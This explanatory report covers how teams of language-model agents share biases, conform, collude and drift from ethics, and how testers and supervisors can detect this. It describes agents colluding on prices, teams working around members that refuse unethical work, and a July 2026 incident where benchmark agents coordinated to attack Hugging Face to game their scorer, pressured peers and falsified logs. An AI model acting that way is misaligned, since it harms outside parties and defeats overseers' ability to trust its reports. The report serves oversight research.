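One case shows that a consistent answer can leave out something important. A 75-year-old man had spinal cord compression and signs of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs, while the autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The patient's real doctors performed that operation first, but his walking kept getting worse over the next year, and they then treated the hydrocephalus.

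The chair's personality shifts every run in the same direction, so it is a shared bias in the sense of the formula, and repeating the discussion can't remove it. In a subset of ten cases, switching the chair and deputy to another model shifted the decisions by 3 to 20 percentage points, less than the autocratic or avoidant persona did. Rotating autocratic and avoidant chairs would bring the overall rate of immediate surgery to about 48%, close to the rate without a persona, but each patient's treatment would depend on which chair handled the case. A neutral prompt, or a rule that fixes in advance which findings justify immediate surgery, would address the cause more directly.

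### Mixed crowds of people and models

People's mistakes are less similar to one another than models' mistakes are, so adding people to a team could help even if they are less accurate. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested this with real news headlines and altered versions that swapped one demographic group for another, such as "men" for "women". People and 18 language models rated how likely each headline was to be true. The average person was right 55% of the time and the average model 61%.

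Abels and Lenaerts used the Q-statistic to compare how much judges' errors overlap. It is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and close to 1 when they mostly fall on the same headlines. The average was 0.39 between people, 0.86 between models, and 0.55 in mixed groups.

They then formed groups of eight and combined the ratings in different ways. A simple average gives every member equal weight. The most flexible method uses headlines with known answers to set each member's weight, and can set different weights for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity. The bias in the table is belief in genuine headlines with good news about White people minus belief in genuine headlines with good news about African Americans, with belief measured from 0 to 1.

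| Group of eight | Accuracy, simple average | Bias, simple average | Accuracy, learned weights | Bias, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 0.17 | 74.9% | 0.08 |
| Random models | 65.2% | 0.24 | 70.1% | 0.14 |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 0.21 | 77.7% | 0.05 |
| Strongest models | 65.4% | 0.24 | 75.2% | 0.11 |
| People and strongest models | 67.8% | 0.23 | 81.3% | 0.04 |

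The simple averages match the formula. The 18 models had an average bias of 0.24 individually, and so did groups of eight. Averaging mainly removes the random variation that had hidden the bias, so a group can show a statistically significant bias that most of its members don't. Abels and Lenaerts write that averaging can therefore make bias worse, but for altered headlines about gender, the group's score of −0.11 is the same as the average of the models' individual scores.

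Adding people hardly reduced the ethnic bias when every member had equal weight, because most people leaned the same way as the models. Human diversity helped only when the method learned how much weight to give each member on each kind of headline. With learned weights, groups of people did better than groups of randomly chosen models, even though the average person was less accurate than the average model, and groups that mixed people and models did best. In groups of the strongest models, adding more models eventually lowered accuracy, because each new one was similar to the others but weaker.

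This approach requires someone to collect human judgments and enough questions with known answers. Many agent teams work on tasks where nobody learns the right answer for months, if ever. The study also used a single set of headlines and models from around 2024, so the exact gains may not carry over to current models.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

When a team agrees on a wrong answer, its agents may have shared the error from the start or adopted it from one another during discussion. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat these as separate failures, which they call monoculture collapse and conformity bias. The distinction matters because a remedy for one can leave the other in place.

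| Cause of the shared error | Remedies that address it | Remedies that leave it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Every member has the same leaning | Retraining, members with different leanings, learned weights | More copies, private votes |
| Each agent explores too little | Rewards for exploration | A vote among agents with the same habit |
| All agents react to the same early results | Separate trials before sharing | Cleaner training text |
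| Agents give way to a majority | Private answers, training to weigh evidence | More agents in the same discussion |
| Each agent lacks facts the others have | Giving every agent all the facts | Private votes |
| The chair's prompt favours one decision | A neutral prompt or fixed criteria | Repeating the discussion |

Sharing had this effect even on Gao and Bai's Bayesian learners, which weren't trained on text, so retraining on cleaner text can't remove a bias that the sharing rule produces. Changing the rule can't remove a bias that every member already has. The models that rated headlines had no contact with one another, and their average kept the full ethnic bias.

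Some biases have two causes, and changing either can help. In the naming game, interaction amplifies the model's unequal responses to certain memories. A developer could retrain the model to respond equally, but when the names are arbitrary, it is easier to have the software assign them at random, much as De Marzo and colleagues did with their two letters. This wouldn't work for "White" and "African", because the agents need the words' meanings to do the task, so the developer would have to change the model's responses or take the choice away from the group.

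## Testing and supervising agent teams

A developer who changes a team's models, prompts or rules needs to test whether the change worked. Testing the agents one at a time takes few resources but misses failures that depend on what the agents write to one another. In the naming game, for example, Llama's preference for M appeared only after certain failed matches, which don't occur when an agent is tested alone.

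Other failures don't show up in any single agent's behaviour. Suppose two shops let agents set their prices, and each agent keeps its price at £12 as long as the other does. Neither agent does anything unusual, but if competition would bring the price down to £9, customers pay a third more than they should. An inspector would have to look at the whole market to notice the problem.

### Collusion and conformity in simulated teams

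In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 risks of this kind. In one simulation, agents sold goods and could repeatedly adjust their prices. In another, they competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to move up the queue. In others, panels of agents had to agree on a decision, or agents worked in a chain where each saw only what the previous one had passed on.

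Collusion-like behaviour and conformity both appeared with what the researchers call "non-trivial frequency" across repeated trials and many conditions. Sellers drifted towards high prices even though they had no channel for making a deal. Panels moved towards the majority's view even when the moderator agent initially opposed it. When the researchers presented one agent as an authority, later agents dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's position instead.

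Warnings against collusion and instructions to be fair often failed when the harmful strategy still benefited the agents. Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents alone can't prevent these risks. The failed warnings are good evidence against relying on instructions, but training each agent not to collude might work better. High prices are weak evidence of a strategy, because sellers that simply copy one another's last price could also produce them. The researchers built each simulation to make a particular failure possible, so the frequencies don't measure how often real teams fail.

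### What a group test has to vary

*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that a taxonomy of risks can include collusion or herding but can't show which interaction rules, information structures or mixes of agents are enough to produce either. Testers can find out by changing one feature of the team while keeping the task and the agents' goals the same, as Huang and colleagues did.

Some group preferences appear only above a certain number of agents, so testers should include the team size they plan to use. They should also vary which facts each agent sees, for example by comparing a team in which every agent has all the facts with one in which each has only some. The difference in their performance shows how much the team loses by relying on discussion to share facts.

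The order in which agents answer can reverse the team's answer even when the evidence is the same. Suppose five agents answer in turn, as in the information cascade described earlier, and their private clues point to A, A, B, B and B, in that order. The first two answer A, and the other three follow them. If two agents with clues for B answer first instead, all five answer B.

Testers should also try different mixes of models, since replacing one agent can change which preference wins. Finally, they need repeated runs. If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of missing it in all of $n$ runs is

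$$(1-p)^n$$

If a team fails in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that five runs will show no failure, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The sample size is the number of runs, because fifty agents that read one another's messages and all choose A provide one observation of the group, not fifty independent ones.

The number of runs needed to test every combination of features grows quickly. Four team sizes, three ways of dividing the information, three speaking orders and four mixes of models make 144 combinations, or 4,176 runs at 29 runs each. Starting from the planned design and changing one feature at a time takes only 11 combinations and 319 runs, but it can miss failures that occur only when two features change together, such as a particular speaking order in a large group.

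Each result also needs the comparisons described in the first section, with a single agent and with the same number of agents working without contact.

### Teams that are less ethical than their members

In the Anthropic and MATS Program study mentioned earlier, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. Each of the 12 simulated tasks involves a conflict between a business goal and ethics.

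In ten of the tasks, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on actions that US federal agencies had taken against companies. One client is a regional bank that wants to grow and raise its profits. A real lender had done this through discriminatory lending. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns email one another, and one specialist writes the final proposal.

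In the other two tasks, agents write software. One program recommends news articles and must maximise views, but fake articles attract more of them than real ones. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, so the program can save money by missing cases.

The ethics score for the software tasks is based on the share of fake articles or missed sepsis cases. For the consultancy, a language model graded each proposal against principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. That score therefore measures whether a team follows its developer's rules, which is narrower than whether it acts ethically.

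With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than a single agent in all three settings. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics almost disappeared in two of them. The table shows the team's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |
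| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 scored about 0.21 higher than Opus 4.1, both alone and in a team. The better model therefore made the team more ethical but did not close the gap between the team and a single agent.

Refusals explain part of the consultancy gap. When an agent refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. If each of five agents independently refuses 40% of projects, a team that works around refusals stops only when all five refuse, which happens about 1% of the time. The team is less ethical than a single agent even though no agent has changed its mind. Shen and colleagues estimate that refusals account for about 22% of the gap with Opus 4.1. The rest remains when they compare only proposals that do what the client asked.

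Transcripts suggest two further causes. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections or web searches, did that job without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but the others ignored their emails and later stopped including them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself. Transcripts can't establish how much each cause contributes. A direct test would be to give every agent the full brief and see whether the gap closes.

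The automatic grader is unlikely to have caused the gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin gave team proposals an average of 0.38 and single-agent proposals 0.72, compared with the grader's 0.42 and 0.85. The single agent's prompt listed the same roles and asked it to simulate their discussion, so imagining a team wasn't enough to produce the gap. How the teams were organised made little difference across 90 variations with 3 to 16 agents.

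However, the two main findings may partly overlap, because a team that is better at pursuing the stated goal will usually score lower on ethics when profit conflicts with ethics. The researchers gave the single coding agent extra iterations, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They also found no general gap between teams and single agents with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone, while GPT-5-mini had trouble following the format for emails. The study shows that a team can be less ethical than its members, but it doesn't establish that this is usually the case.

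### One decision made 700 times

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began communicating on an improvised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

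Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it, though some only briefly. This share is higher than 700 out of 1,200 because the 1,200 includes every agent that used the board over about five days. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Their aim was to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, using any clues about it they could find at Hugging Face.

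About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, so such a high share may reflect copies reaching the same decision from the same problem and information, rather than conformity. The agents' stated motives fit this explanation. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An AI system labeled these motives, which could overlap, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

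Other evidence suggests that the agents influenced one another. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the group, and at least one did so after another agent pressured it.

The agents' habits on the board seem to have spread both through independent invention and through copying. Two agents created personal inboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently didn't know about the first inbox. Another agent later looked at an existing inbox and deliberately copied the idea.

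Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough, but the timing doesn't show whether conformity caused the rise. The report gave all the agents a new reason to join at the same time as they could see others joining. A better test would give isolated copies of the model the same report, with and without the number of agents already taking part. If 90% joined without seeing the number, we wouldn't need conformity to explain the result. The investigators couldn't run this test because they had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

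The incident is therefore best described as a mixture, in unknown proportions. But communication can do great harm even without conformity. Suppose one agent in 1,000 discovers a harmful opportunity, and 90% of agents would take it if they knew about it. Among 1,000 isolated agents, about one will take it, but if the agents share their discoveries, about 900 will. Testers should therefore also check what an agent does with a discovery that another agent shares with it.

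The agents didn't always go along with one another. One asked the board whether it should email a real person for access to a dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. At least one agent refused to join the attack. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and no cases of an agent trying to do so.

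### Why an AI judge may add little

Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than people could read in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This was also the second model involved in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent described a malicious action in harmless-sounding terms, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

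A judge that shares the team's errors may approve them with confidence. Suppose a team gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong. A judge that catches 80% of mistakes, and whose own errors are unrelated to the team's, would leave 40 wrong. But suppose half of the team's mistakes come from a misreading that the judge shares. If the judge catches none of these and 80% of the rest, it leaves 120. Adding a second judge that runs on the same model would reduce this to 104, and no number of such judges could reduce it below 100. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own output, can make this worse.

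A developer can measure this problem by planting known mistakes in the team's work and counting how many the judge catches. The planted mistakes should resemble ones the team really makes, because a judge that spots random typos may still miss a shared misreading. The judge should also see the case and the answer without the team's discussion, so it is less likely to adopt the team's viewpoint. For tasks without a clear right answer, people can grade a sample, as in Shen and colleagues' study.

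### People follow biased advice too

An alternative is to add a human supervisor, but that person may follow the AI's bias instead of correcting it. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States. In each of 1,526 scenarios, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one of the two groups.

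The participants believed they were seeing recommendations from a real AI system, but the researchers had set the bias themselves. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as sales engineer or nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants who chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% |
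| Moderately favour other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always favour White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always favour other candidates | 0% | 9% |

The percentages for participants are estimates from a statistical model. Without biased advice, people treated the groups equally. They followed moderately biased advice almost exactly and corrected only slightly for extreme bias. In some conditions, even people who thought the advice was poor or unimportant followed it.

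Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. This result is uncertain because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The participants were not professional recruiters, and the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. Because no single shortlist was clearly wrong, human reviewers who check one decision at a time may miss the bias. With moderately biased advice, a reviewer would need to compare about 30 shortlists to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

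A supervisor might do better by writing down their own judgment before seeing the team's answer, as Deutsch and Gerard's students did, although nobody in Wilson and colleagues' study tried this. It would take much longer, so a company might do it for only a random sample of decisions.

### What a supervisor can check

Supervisors often don't know the right answer, but they can check how the team reached its answer. The software should save each agent's first answer before the agents see each other's. If all the agents started with the same wrong answer, discussion didn't create the error. If three out of five started with answer B and all five ended with answer A, someone should read the discussion to find out why. Unanimous first answers are less reassuring when the agents are copies of one model.

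Supervisors can next check whether agents changed their answers without new evidence. For each change, the software can list what the agent had read since its previous answer. A new test result is a good reason to switch, but a fourth agent repeating the third one's claim usually isn't. This check can't be fully automatic because some good arguments contain no new facts, as when one agent points out an arithmetic mistake in another's work. An agent that followed the majority may also invent a convincing reason afterward.

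A supervisor can replay the moment when an agent changed its mind, which isn't possible with a person. The software gives the agent the same facts and arguments again, but includes the names and number of agents behind each answer in only some of the replays. If the agent switches in 18 of 20 replays with the names and numbers and in only 5 of 20 without them, they account for most of the switching, rather than the arguments.

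Comparing outcomes across runs can reveal biases that no single decision shows. For a hiring team, a supervisor could run the same applications several times with the names swapped and compare who gets an interview. For a team that must choose between equivalent options, the supervisor could check whether the team picks one much more often than the others. A record of successful decisions wouldn't reveal the kind of under-exploration seen in the hiring game.

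The supervisor should also check which agents stop receiving messages. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, this would have shown that agents were excluding others who had raised ethical concerns. The software could forward such concerns to a person, so that the rest of the team can't ignore them, and give agents a direct way to report problems. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents noted that they had no obvious way to contact a human, but they also didn't look for one, so a reporting channel might get little use.

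All these checks depend on accurate records. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained entries the agents had falsified, in what appeared to be small experiments. The supervisor should therefore have a copy of the log that the agents can't change and that records their actions independently of what they report.
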